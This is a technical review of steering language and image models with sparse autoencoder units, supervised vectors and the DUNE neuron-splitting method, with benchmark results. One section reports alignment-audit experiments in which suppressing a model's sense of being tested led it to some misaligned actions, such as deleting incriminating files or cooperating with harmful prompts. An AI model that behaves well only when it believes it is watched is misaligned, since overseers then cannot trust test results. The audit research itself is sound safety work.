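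ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction w for both tasks. For each token's activation x, it computes ReLU(w·x). During training, it averages the k largest of these values in a text and adds that multiple of w to every activation. It then adjusts w so that the edited model gives a high probability to the responses containing the concept, with a penalty that keeps the values outside the top k small. Difference in means computes its vector from the activations alone, without taking into account how the vector changes the output. However, a steering vector trained only to make those responses more probable averaged 0.026, the lowest score of all, so training for the output isn't enough by itself.

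The detection scores need some caution, because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in text that language models generate. In the training examples, GPT-4o mini also wrote the responses with the concept, while Gemma wrote the ones without it. A trained method could partly learn to recognise which model wrote a response, but an existing SAE unit could not, because it isn't trained on these examples.

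### What the low scores count against

The SAE's low scores could come from the units, from their labels, or from the particular dictionaries. Wu and colleagues also tested a version that helps separate these explanations. They ignored the Neuronpedia label and chose the SAE unit that best distinguished training examples with the concept from those without it. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE usually contained a unit that could detect the concept, but the label pointed to the wrong one. Some of this improvement may again come from recognising the writer.

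Steering didn't improve, however. The search considered only what activates a unit. For the concepts that remained after Arad and colleagues filtered by output score, steering with SAE units came fairly close to ReFT-r1 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

Using SAE labels as the concept list gives every concept a unit of its own, but it can also put SAEs at a disadvantage, because a wrong label hurts only the SAE. Suppose a unit labelled "rental services" really responds to equipment of any kind. A steering vector trained on examples of rental services will represent that concept, and a prompt will name it, but the SAE unit will make the model write about equipment and get a concept rating of 0. Wu and colleagues partly accept this point, saying that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that the SAEs' poor performance is at least partly due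 to the labelling.

The SAEs all came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma models. For Gemma-2-2B, they were fitted to the base model, while the benchmark steered the version tuned to follow instructions. This mismatch can't be the main problem, because the scores for Gemma-2-9B are similar. The kind of edit wasn't the main problem either. Wu and colleagues added the unit's direction to the activations, and clamping the unit instead lowered the average to 0.088.

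AxBench is therefore good evidence against choosing a unit by its automatic label and expecting it to steer the model. It is much weaker evidence against SAE directions in general, because it does not test the alternative of first finding the units that steer best and then labeling them.

### Choosing and naming units with labelled data

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) take posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and match the tags to units in Gemma-2-9B. They count a unit as flagging a post if the unit is active on more than a certain fraction of the post's tokens. They try fractions from 0.05 to 0.95 and keep the best one for each pair of unit and tag.

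To score a pair, let t be the share of posts with the tag that the unit flags, and f the share of posts without it that the unit also flags. Their score, a version of the F1 score that doesn't depend on how common the tag is, is equivalent to

2t / (1 + t + f(1 − π₀)/π₀).

The constant π₀ is the assumed frequency of the tag. It is set to 0.001, so false alarms lower the score sharply. A unit that flags 60% of baseball posts and 0.1% of other posts scores 0.46, while one that flags 90% and 1% scores 0.15. With π₀ at 0.5, the second unit would score higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.75.

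Jørgensen and Hansen leave out tags with fewer than 50 posts, remove units with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best pairs of tags and units. They then clamp each unit, keeping the reconstruction error, and generate 20 responses per pair at each of 20 strengths. They rate the responses as in AxBench, with the tag as the concept, and choose the strength for each pair by cross-validation. Wu and colleagues say that they also chose a separate strength for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing one for each unit as a departure from it. The difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen had more responses to choose from.

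With these units, steering on several forums reached the level of AxBench's LoRA scores for Gemma-2-9B (0.602 and 0.580). AxBench's SAE scores for the same model are 0.191 and 0.140. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random units with their Neuronpedia labels and got results largely consistent with AxBench's low SAE scores, so the improvement doesn't come from an easier test procedure. They tuned the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, but it also worked in layer 17, which they hadn't used for tuning.

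Two of their examples show how the scores work. With the "alcohol" unit turned up, the model correctly translates "good evening" into French as "Bonsoir" but adds a warning to drink responsibly, and the response scores 1.5 overall. With the "China" unit turned up, the model answers a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This response gets a concept rating of 2 but an overall score of 0 because it ignores the question.

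The comparison with LoRA is uneven. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's scores from AxBench, where it was trained on the Neuronpedia concepts, and did not train it on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting improved when it used the tags, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier for the model to interpret than many automatic labels, so LoRA might have improved too. Using the 50 best pairs also favors the SAE, because these are the concepts for which it has a good unit. A user may want a concept that isn't among them.

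Easier labels are only part of the explanation. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected units their old Neuronpedia labels, those units still steered better than random ones, even without selection by output score, so the method finds better units as well as better labels. On the concept rating alone, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed, which suggests that most of the remaining gap comes from less fluent or less relevant text. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with SAE units as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in a product.

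Some of the zeros may be errors by the language model judge. When asked to clarify the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" with the "cavalry" unit turned up, the model mentioned a horse. With the "spain" unit turned up, it wrote a comment in Spanish. Both responses got a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, students gave some higher ratings than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge was biased towards one steering method over another.

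Jørgensen and Hansen also question the importance of sparsity. Wang and colleagues had found the clearest link between interpretability and steering in their sparsest SAEs, and AxBench used SAEs with more active units per token. Jørgensen and Hansen's main results use very sparse SAEs, with about ten active units per token, but less sparse ones steered about as well. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, because a good selection method can find units that steer well even in an SAE whose overall interpretability only weakly predicts steering.

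The method did not carry over to another model family. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well using SAEs from the Llama Scope collection. It is unclear whether the SAEs, the model or the settings tuned for Gemma were responsible. So far, the strong result has been shown only for selected concepts in two layers of one model.

### Cleaning up a steering vector with SAE units

An SAE can also help build a steering vector from labelled examples. These examples contain much besides the concept, and some of it ends up in the vector. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using an SAE to rebuild the examples' activations, with emphasis on the units that best separate examples with the concept from those without it. The method then computes the steering vector from the rebuilt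 activations, using either difference in means or a linear probe.

For difference in means, the effect is easy to write down. If the rebuilt activations contain only a set S of selected units, the vector is

v = Σ (mᵢ⁺ − mᵢ⁻) dᵢ, summed over the units i in S,

where dᵢ is the direction of unit i, and mᵢ⁺ and mᵢ⁻ are its average values on examples with and without the concept. The ordinary vector would include every other unit too, along with the reconstruction error. Suppose a small set of examples happens to mention the weather slightly more often when the concept is present. The weather unit then makes a small contribution to the ordinary vector, and the selection removes it.

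This won't remove something that always accompanies the concept, because its unit separates the two groups just as well.

Zhao and colleagues report that the method raises the rate of successful steering by 4–16% across six concepts. The results in an earlier version of the paper are more mixed. One comparison on Llama-3.1-8B shows a gain of only 2 points, and several on Gemma-2-2B show no gain or a small loss. The method seems to be a useful refinement for some models and concepts. But because it combines several SAE units with weights taken from labelled data, its results aren't evidence that single units are good steering vectors.

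### What is left of the unsupervised advantage

All three methods described above for improving on the Neuronpedia labels use labelled data. This reduces the advantage an SAE should have where labels are scarce, since it learns its directions without them. *SAE-SSV*, by He, Jin and colleagues, uses labels twice, first to find a small group of SAE units relevant to a task and then to learn a steering vector from that group. Its tasks include sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning.

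Someone who already has labels can use them without an SAE. In AxBench, difference in means averaged 0.239, while an SAE unit selected using the same 144 labeled examples averaged 0.157. ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543, and generating its training examples cost about $0.008 per concept. Wu and colleagues used both methods to build dictionaries of about 16,000 concepts, similar in size to a small SAE, and users can add new concepts without retraining the rest. So for a concept that the user can name and illustrate with examples, training an SAE without labels saves very little.

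Selecting units by output score is an exception because it needs no labelled examples, but the user still has to check whether any of the selected units matches the intended concept.

SAEs have a clearer advantage in finding concepts nobody thought to look for. A steering vector requires someone to choose the concept first, while an SAE produces thousands of candidates to inspect. AxBench depends on this, since the 16,000 concepts in its supervised dictionaries came from lists of SAE units. An SAE could therefore find the concepts and a supervised method could steer with them. Wu and colleagues also describe the two approaches as complementary.

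### Steering in Anthropic's alignment audits

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment that used ten SAE units to investigate whether a model behaves well partly because it recognises that it is being tested. Four had become more active on tests of misaligned behaviour during training, and had labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The other six had related labels, such as "Living in a simulation or dream". Anthropic also used four contrastive vectors, each the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, for example one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one.

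The researchers steered against each direction at every token. In one set of 100 prompts, the model could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in over 80% of its responses and never took the misaligned action. Steering against any of the directions made it mention testing less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% at most, and for most directions it was between 1% and 5% or stayed at 0. The earlier model Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions about 11% of the time without steering.

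Ten random SAE units, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones, reduced mentions of testing less and produced no misaligned actions. It is therefore unlikely that equally strong steering in any direction would have had the same effect. The misaligned actions might still have occurred because a steering direction combined recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, although Anthropic considers this less likely given what the units and prompts are about. Steering might also have weakened the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the deliberation usual in such cases.

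The size of the effect depended on the scenario. On 50 prompts that tempt the model to sabotage research, misaligned actions rose from 0 to a few per cent (one to a few responses). They stayed at 0 on a test about financial crimes. In longer simulated conversations, the "Fake or suspicious content" unit and the fictional-versus-real vector each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random units. No setting made the model's behaviour more concerning than that of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

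These experiments don't show whether SAE units or contrastive vectors work better. Anthropic scaled the SAE units to the same length but left the contrastive vectors at different lengths, and it tuned the strengths by hand. The task also differs from AxBench's. A unit can be useful in an audit if suppressing it changes a decision, even if turning it up would never produce good text about its concept.

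Anthropic also tried SAE units, among other practical tools, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to results quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's representations of being tested led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. This could mean that the model is more likely to assist misuse in real use than in tests. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would have the same suspicion in real use. Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with three contrastive vectors. The effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than in previous models, but still modest.

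## Splitting neurons into units without changing the model

An SAE's reconstruction error causes trouble in steering whether one keeps it or drops it. Bağcı and colleagues measured the damage from dropping it in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that can describe images, by replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction and making no other edits. They tracked one object in each caption. With the Archetypal SAE, that object disappeared from 9.1% of the captions, as did about 20% of the other objects. With three other types of SAE, the corresponding losses were 2–3% and 5–8%. The unmodified model scored 1.1% and 2.8%, presumably because of scoring errors.

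Keeping the error avoids this damage, but the error may contain part of the concept. In the earlier example, setting the only active unit to zero left a remainder of (0.3, 0.4), which still points in the concept's direction.

DUNE divides the weights of the model's own neurons into units instead of training a new dictionary. The decomposition is lossless, so it leaves no error to keep or drop.

### Earlier ways to split a neuron

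Splitting neurons one at a time predates DUNE. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took the 100 images that most strongly activated a neuron in the image classifier Inception V3. They grouped these images by how similar the whole layer's activations were, removed outliers, and averaged the activations in each group. Each average gives a direction, which they call a concept vector.

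In O'Mahony and colleagues' study, neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and the method found a vector for each. Three more of the neuron's top images showed a net-like pattern, but the method discards groups of fewer than five images, so nets got no vector. A dataset with more pictures of nets might well have produced one, and the study lists the reliance on the clustering data as a limitation. The user's settings also affect how a neuron is split. Another neuron splits into underwater scenes and scuba divers at one distance threshold but remains a single concept at a higher one.

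Another drawback of grouping images by the whole layer's activations is that those activations also reflect everything else in the picture. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) gives the example of a neuron for vegetation on the horizon. Two images can activate it for the same reason but produce very different activations across the layer if one also contains an aeroplane and the other a boat.

PURE instead groups the images by what made the neuron fire. For a neuron with activation A_k and each neuron i in the layer below, it computes

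A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i,

which estimates how much neuron i contributed. If a neuron responds to hairy dogs and to mazes, the dog images should draw on one set of lower neurons and the maze images on another. PURE sorts the contribution patterns into a fixed number of groups, usually two, and treats each group as a "virtual" neuron. Dreyer and colleagues tested this on three ResNet image classifiers, using CLIP to judge how similar the image regions in each group were. PURE's groups were more coherent than groups based on activations.

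PURE assigns a new image to the virtual neuron with the nearest contribution pattern, so the image always joins an existing group, even if it shows something that was missing from the 100 images.

Both methods leave the model unchanged, but neither replaces the neuron with parts that can be edited separately. PURE only sorts inputs, and the concept vectors don't add up to the original neuron. Hesse and colleagues (2025) built separate units in convolutional networks, but Bağcı and colleagues point out that this method needs labels and leaves a residual neuron that can't be interpreted.

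### How DUNE divides the weights

DUNE works on any entry of an activation that is a weighted sum of the previous layer's entries, possibly before a nonlinear function. Such an entry, which the paper also calls a neuron, has the value

a = w·q + b,

where q is the previous layer's activation, w holds the neuron's weights and b is its bias. The method then has five steps.

1. **Collect the strongest activations.** DUNE runs the probing dataset through the model and keeps the k instances with the highest values of a. An instance is one position in an image, such as a patch, so one picture can supply several. In the main test, the dataset had two random tokens from each ImageNet training image, and k was 400,000, about a sixth of the total.
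2. **Calculate the contributions.** For each instance, DUNE multiplies the weights and the previous activation entry by entry to get c = w ⊙ q. The entries of c add up to a − b, so they show exactly how much each lower neuron contributed. DUNE then scales c to length 1, so that the grouping depends on which neurons contributed and not on how strongly the instance activated the neuron.
3. **Group the contributions.** A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for dense groups of similar vectors. It determines the number of groups itself and leaves out unclear cases. If it finds only one group, the neuron stays whole. Otherwise, DUNE averages the vectors in each group, giving more weight to those that clearly belong, and scales the result to length 1. This average is the group's representative, r.
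4. **Assign the weights.** Each group gets its own subunit. For each lower neuron j, DUNE compares the sizes of the jth entries of the representatives. A group wins the whole weight w_j if its entry is still larger than every other group's after multiplication by a margin ρ between 0 and 1. Several groups can also win a weight together and share it equally. If there is no winner, all groups get an equal share.
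5. **Add the subunits.** The model computes the subunits separately and adds them up to recover the original neuron's value.

Take a neuron with weights (3, 2, 1), no bias, and two groups with the representatives (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). Suppose the first group contains images of dogs and the second images of oceans, and ρ = 0.5. For the first weight, 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 is greater than 0.1, so the dog subunit gets all of it. The ocean subunit gets the second weight for the same reason. For the third, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 is less than 0.4, so the subunits share it. The result is

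dog subunit: (3, 0, 0.5)
ocean subunit: (0, 2, 0.5).

A smaller ρ makes it harder for a group to win a weight. At ρ = 0.1, neither group would win any, so both subunits would have the weights (1.5, 1, 0.5) and be identical copies of the original neuron at half strength. DUNE tries 20 values of ρ for each neuron and keeps the one that makes each subunit respond most selectively to its own group. In an ablation, a single value below 1 for all neurons worked about as well.

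### The sum carries over, the meaning may not

For the input (1, 1, 2), the dog subunit computes 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 and the ocean subunit 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. Their total is 7, the same as the original neuron's 3 + 2 + 2. This is true of any input, because the subunits' weights add up to the original weights:

w⁽¹⁾·q + w⁽²⁾·q = (w⁽¹⁾ + w⁽²⁾)·q = w·q.

DUNE also splits the bias b into parts that add up to b. The sum is therefore exact by construction, apart from rounding, for images from another dataset, random noise, and activations already edited in an earlier layer.

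The argument does not establish what the subunits respond to. Suppose the probing dataset contained no violins, and a violin produces the input (0, 0, 4). Both subunits then have the value 2. The total is still 4, as before the split, but because violins have no subunit of their own, the violin is represented as part dog and part ocean. A new concept could also activate the same lower neuron as dogs and produce (2, 0, 0). The dog subunit would then have the value 6 and the ocean subunit 0, which would look like clear evidence of a dog.

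This also affects steering. Zeroing the dog subunit on a violin image removes half of the neuron's value, even though the image contains no dog.

Subunits have another limit, even on familiar data. The later layers receive only the sum of the subunits, so increasing any one of them by the same amount has the same effect. For the input (1, 1, 2), adding 2 to either subunit raises the neuron's value from 7 to 9. Turning up a dog subunit by a fixed amount is therefore the same edit as turning up the whole neuron by that amount. The subunits differ in what they read from the previous layer, but they all add to the same neuron's value. An SAE unit, by contrast, has its own direction in the dictionary.

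Zeroing a subunit, by contrast, removes only what it contributes on that input. In the same example, zeroing the dog subunit leaves 3 and zeroing the ocean subunit leaves 4. DUNE should therefore be more useful for removing a concept than for adding one. Removing a concept may still require editing many subunits, because DUNE splits each neuron independently and several neurons can each have a subunit for dogs.

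### Results on DINOv2

Bağcı and colleagues ran their main test on the last layer of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. They divided its 768 neurons into about eight times as many subunits and compared these with SAEs of the same size. All methods used ImageNet training images as the probing dataset and separate ImageNet images for evaluation.

C-Score measures how coherent a unit is. It takes the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly and compares DINOv2's own activations at the places where the unit responds. A score of 100 means these activations all point in the same direction. Accuracy is how often a classifier identifies ImageNet images correctly from the rebuilt activations. R² measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. Stability measures how similar the units are when the method runs again on the same data.

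| Method | C-Score | Accuracy | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 84.3 | 100 | – |
| PCA, full width | 23.4 | 84.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 86.9 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 82.9 | 90.3 | 78.1 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 84.3 | 100 | 91.7 |

PCA's units rebuild every activation exactly but are less coherent than the neurons, so a lossless decomposition isn't necessarily useful. Splitting the neurons' weights into random groups doesn't help either (C-Score 35.7). DUNE's gain must therefore come from how it groups the contributions, not simply from having more units.

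Two variants that cluster the layer's activations directly reached C-Scores of about 80, far above DUNE's, but Bağcı and colleagues explain that these variants build their units in the same activation space used to calculate the score. DUNE may get a little of the same advantage, since the contributions it clusters come from the inputs that produce those activations. However, a similar test that uses CLIP to compare the images gives the same ranking, with 68.0 for DUNE, 65.5 for the Matching Pursuit SAE and 59.9 for the original neurons.

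SIM@1 measures how well a unit's concept predicts its activation, including on images that activate the unit only weakly. DUNE raised it from 10.5 for the original neurons to 34.1, while the variants with C-Scores near 80 reached only 26–27. DUNE's lead over SAEs is less consistent on this measure. Bağcı and colleagues repeated the comparison with four SAEs in eight other settings, changing the layer, model size, model family or number of units. DUNE had the lowest SIM@1 of the five methods in three of these settings. On ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, it scored 18.5, barely above the original neurons' 18.2.

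The stability test also kept the data fixed, so it doesn't show whether different data would produce similar subunits. Unlike an SAE, DUNE has no random start, and its small variation comes from rounding in the clustering software.

### Mixed results on language models

DUNE works on language models without any change to the algorithm. Bağcı and colleagues tested it on two small models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, and measured the units' interpretability in four ways. AutoInterp tests whether a unit's description predicts which new texts activate it, and Simulation tests whether it predicts how strongly. In Intruder, a language model tries to find the one passage in five that does not activate the unit. Embedding tests whether a separate text encoder can distinguish passages that activate the unit from others. The table gives results for layer 16 of Gemma, where DUNE had about 25 subunits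 per neuron.

| Method | AutoInterp | Intruder | Embedding | Simulation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 62.1 | 20.3 | 66.9 | 1.5 | 100 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 80.7 | 27.8 | 83.0 | 7.0 | 94.3 |
| Transcoder (small) | 80.7 | 32.3 | 84.7 | 4.7 | 54.0 |
| DUNE | 75.9 | 20.8 | 69.5 | 8.3 | 100 |

DUNE has the best Simulation score of the methods tested, but it does much worse than the SAE on the other three interpretability measures. Guessing among five passages would give an Intruder score of 20, so DUNE's 20.8 is hardly better than chance.

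One reason is that most inputs give each DUNE subunit at least a small value, as the violin did in the example, while most SAE units are exactly zero. The usual AutoInterp test counts a unit as active above 1% of its maximum, which includes many weak responses that have little to do with the strongest ones. When Bağcı and colleagues raised the threshold to 25%, DUNE's AutoInterp score rose to 85.5, the highest of any method at that threshold. At 75%, its Intruder score reached 38.3, compared with 42.6 for the BatchTopK SAE.

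These higher scores apply only when a subunit is strongly active. That may be enough for learning what a subunit mainly responds to, but it's less reassuring for steering, because clamping or zeroing a subunit also affects texts that activate it weakly.

The automatic description of neuron 139 in the same layer is about software development, although the neuron also responds to ordinary conversation. Splitting it produces 24 subunits, including ones for the first lines of scripts, font settings in web pages and politics in the Middle East.

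The rankings changed in the other two tests. In layer 13 of Gemma, at least one SAE or transcoder beat DUNE on every interpretability measure. In Qwen, DUNE came second to the Matching Pursuit SAE on AutoInterp, with 74.4 against 78.3. Its Embedding score of 68.5 was higher than the SAEs' but slightly lower than the original neurons' 69.8. R² was 100% in all three layers. The language-model experiments did not include steering.

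### Removing objects from captions

For the steering test, Bağcı and colleagues used LLaVA-OneVision again. They formed 2,960 image–concept pairs, 80 for each of 37 object categories, from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. In each pair, the object appears in the picture and in the model's caption. The aim is to remove that object from the caption while keeping the other objects. They excluded five pairs because the model used to judge the captions did not detect the object in the original caption.

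The researchers choose which subunits to edit using a question about the image, such as "Is there a dog?" They use attribution patching to estimate how much each subunit raises the score for "Yes" relative to "No". This method multiplies the subunit's activation by the rate at which a small change in that activation would alter the difference between the two scores. The researchers select the subunits with the largest positive effects until the selection accounts for a fixed share of the total positive effect. They tried five shares, from 20% to 100%, and nine values for the selected subunits, including zero and positive and negative multiples of each subunit's maximum.

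Utility is the percentage of targets removed multiplied by the percentage of other objects retained, divided by 100. A perfect edit scores 100, while an edit that does nothing or deletes everything scores 0. The table gives the best of the 45 settings for each method.

| Method | Targets removed | Other objects retained | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypal SAE | 45.0% | 46.0% | 20.7 |
| Original neurons | 55.4% | 41.3% | 22.9 |
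| Matryoshka SAE | 47.7% | 59.9% | 28.6 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 47.5% | 64.0% | 30.4 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 52.9% | 60.4% | 31.9 |
| DUNE | 69.1% | 56.3% | 38.9 |

DUNE's utility of 38.89 is the highest by a clear margin, but it's low in absolute terms. The target was still in 31% of the captions, and 44% of the other objects had disappeared. An edit that deleted each object with a 50% chance, whether or not it was the target, would remove half of the targets and keep half of the other objects, for a utility of 25. Steering the original neurons scored below that. DUNE's higher score means its edits were selective for the target, but only somewhat.

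Smaller edits weren't more precise. When the researchers zeroed only enough subunits to account for 20% of the positive effect, 11% of the targets disappeared, along with 16% of the other objects.

DUNE did best with zeroing, as expected from how its subunits work. Its best setting zeroes every subunit with a positive effect on the answer, so it has no steering strength to tune. The SAEs did poorly with zeroing (utilities below 10), and most needed negative values to reach the scores in the table.

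The score doesn't measure what the edit adds to the caption. In one example, removing the dog made the model mention a bird instead, and in another, removing the train made it describe a tractor on a gravel path. Both captions count as successful removals, although someone using the model would probably see them as new errors.

Because the selection is redone for each image, the benchmark doesn't test whether suppressing a subunit labelled "dog" removes dogs from captions in general. The first version of the paper, which called the method ELUDe, came closer to that. It labelled the subunits automatically and suppressed those labelled "dog" for a photograph of a dog on a motorcycle. The caption then described a man wearing the bandana and sunglasses that the dog wears in the photograph. That version illustrated steering with examples like this one but had no steering benchmark.

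### Which data the tests changed

The steering benchmark may already be a test on new data. According to the appendix, all methods use ImageNet, while the captions describe COCO photographs. However, the appendix's table of settings for each model leaves out LLaVA-OneVision, so only one general statement supports the claim that its subunits came from ImageNet.

If the subunits did come from ImageNet, the result shows that they are still somewhat useful on other photographs. It doesn't show how much less useful they became, because there is no matching test on ImageNet pictures. A subunit could also respond to a different concept on the new data without affecting the score. For example, if it responded to dogs on ImageNet and to sofas on COCO, attribution patching could still select it for removing a sofa.

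The generalisation tests show how well the procedure works on other networks, but not whether an existing set of subunits keeps its meaning on other images. For each new model or layer, Bağcı and colleagues built new subunits from ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet. The repeated runs used different random tokens from the same ImageNet training pictures, so they varied the sample but not the kind of data.

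The first version of the paper described the choice of probing dataset as dependent on the task and the user, and it also used ImageNet training images for the main comparison. Its generalisation tests varied the same four things: layer, model size, model family and number of units. None of the vision tests builds the subunits from a different image collection to see which concepts appear or disappear.

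## Whether one concept can be steered without moving others

DUNE's best edit removed 44% of the objects that should have stayed in the captions. Side effects like this are easy to miss because most steering tests measure one concept at a time. AxBench also rates fluency and how well the text follows the instruction, but a cheerfulness unit that also put every sentence into the past tense could still get a full score.

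### Selectivity and independence

An edit is selective if it changes only its target concept. Two edits are independent if their combined effect is the sum of their separate effects. Suppose turning up a sentiment unit raises a positive-sentiment score by 3 and a past-tense score by 1, while turning up a tense unit raises the past-tense score by 2 and the positive-sentiment score by 1. Neither edit is selective, but if they are independent, making both raises the positive-sentiment score by 4 and the past-tense score by 3.

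Independence is the easier property to achieve. If a concept's score is a linear function of the activation, u·x, then adding αd₁ and βd₂ changes it by

u·(αd₁ + βd₂) = αu·d₁ + βu·d₂.

The combined effect of the two edits is the sum of their separate effects, whatever the two directions are. The first edit is selective only if d₁ is also at right angles to the vector u of every concept except the one it is meant to change.

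Steering a unit that correlates with only one concept may still change other concepts, because later layers may respond to the unit's direction in other ways too.

### A test with four known concepts

Measuring the side effects of steering requires data labeled for several concepts at once. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated such data from a grammar. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantasy. The training set has 382,459 sentences and the test set 1,007. The researchers could raise the correlation between the positive and science labels from 0 to 1 by adding more positive science sentences to the training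 set, while keeping the test set balanced.

They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained four types of SAE on the activations:

- ReLU SAEs have the standard design.
- Top-K SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest unit values.
- SpADE SAEs calculate a unit's value from the distance between the activation and a reference point.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the differences between the activations of two sentences.

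For comparison, they also trained probes on the labels and tested public SAEs fitted to ordinary text.

The first score is the average test-set correlation between each concept and the unit that correlates best with it. Probes scored highest until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9, where their scores fell sharply. SSAE scores stayed steady even when positive sentiment and science always occurred together. The public SAEs scored about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences.

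Other scores help explain why the SAEs' correlations were far from perfect. Let pⱼ be the share of a unit's usefulness to a classifier that comes from predicting concept j. The unit's disentanglement is

D = 1 + Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, D is 1 if the unit helps predict only one concept, 0.5 if it helps equally with two, and 0 if it helps equally with all four. Completeness is calculated with the same formula, but measures whether a concept depends on one unit or many.

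The SAEs had high disentanglement and low completeness. Most units were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many units. A probe generally needed about ten units before its performance levelled off. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering with one unit might be too weak to change its concept, but they did not expect it to change other concepts much.

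### Units that look disentangled but steer several concepts

For each value of each concept, the researchers clamped the best-correlated unit to five times its maximum training value, keeping the reconstruction error. They then used a probe on the model's final layer to measure how the scores for all the concepts changed. Selectivity is the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes in the other concepts. The table gives the average selectivity, with the best unit's score in brackets.

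| SAE | Training correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering generally raised the target's score, but it also changed other concepts. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. For positive sentiment, that total covers eight values of other concepts, so each changes by half as much as the target on average. A shift in tense also tends to count twice, since the score for "past" goes up and the score for "present" goes down. Even at the highest selectivity in the table, 1.29, the side effects add up to more than three-quarters of the intended effect.

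The correlation in the training data doesn't explain the low scores. Selectivity was sometimes lower at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1, but more often it was higher.

The researchers also steered with two units at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. Using strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum value, they found an R² of 0.98 to 1.00 for every SAE in the table. The effects therefore added almost perfectly, a form of independence that Mueller and colleagues call disjointness. This is close to guaranteed for the SSAEs, because they work on the final layer and the probe's scores are a linear function of that layer. The result is more informative for the other SAEs, which were in the middle of the model.

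Independence can still be useful, because it lets one edit cancel the known side effects of another. In the earlier example, suppose the effects are proportional to the size of the edit. Turning the tense unit down half as far as the sentiment unit is turned up would leave past tense unchanged and raise positive sentiment by 2.5. But the side effects have to be measured first, which requires labels for every concept that should stay the same.

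The sentences are much simpler than ordinary text, and the measurements come from a probe rather than from what the model writes. Mueller and colleagues checked on unedited activations that the probe's scores for one concept did not respond to other concepts. But clamping a unit to five times its maximum may produce activations unlike those the probe learned from, so some of the measured side effects could be probe errors.

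### Concepts that occur together

If every science sentence in a dataset is positive, the data can't show which part of the activation stands for science and which for positivity. Mueller and colleagues note that even a few examples where the concepts occur separately are enough, in theory, to tell them apart.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, studied how correlation affects steering with an autoencoder that takes the concept's label as a separate input. Its encoder e turns an activation x into a code z, which should contain no information about the concept c. Its decoder d rebuilds the activation from z and c. Training minimises

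‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c),

where HSIC measures the statistical dependence between the code and the label. To steer, one keeps the code and decodes it with a different label c′.

Suppose x = f(u, c), where c is the concept and u is everything else about the input. The ideal edit changes c to c′ and keeps u fixed, giving f(u, c′). Simai and colleagues prove that the decoder produces exactly this if reconstruction is perfect, the code and u are each independent of c, and u satisfies a mild technical condition. But if u and c are correlated, part of u carries information about c, so the code can't keep all of u while removing all information about c.

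They varied the correlation in a simulation where u consists of three random numbers. They set the concept using the first number, u₁, and random noise ε:

s = αu₁ + √(1 − α²) ε.

The concept has four classes, one for each quarter of the values of s. At α = 0 the class does not depend on u₁, and at α = 1 it depends only on u₁. Because the researchers chose f, they could calculate the ideal result and measure how far the edited activation was from it. They also used a probe to check whether the edited activation belonged to the target class.

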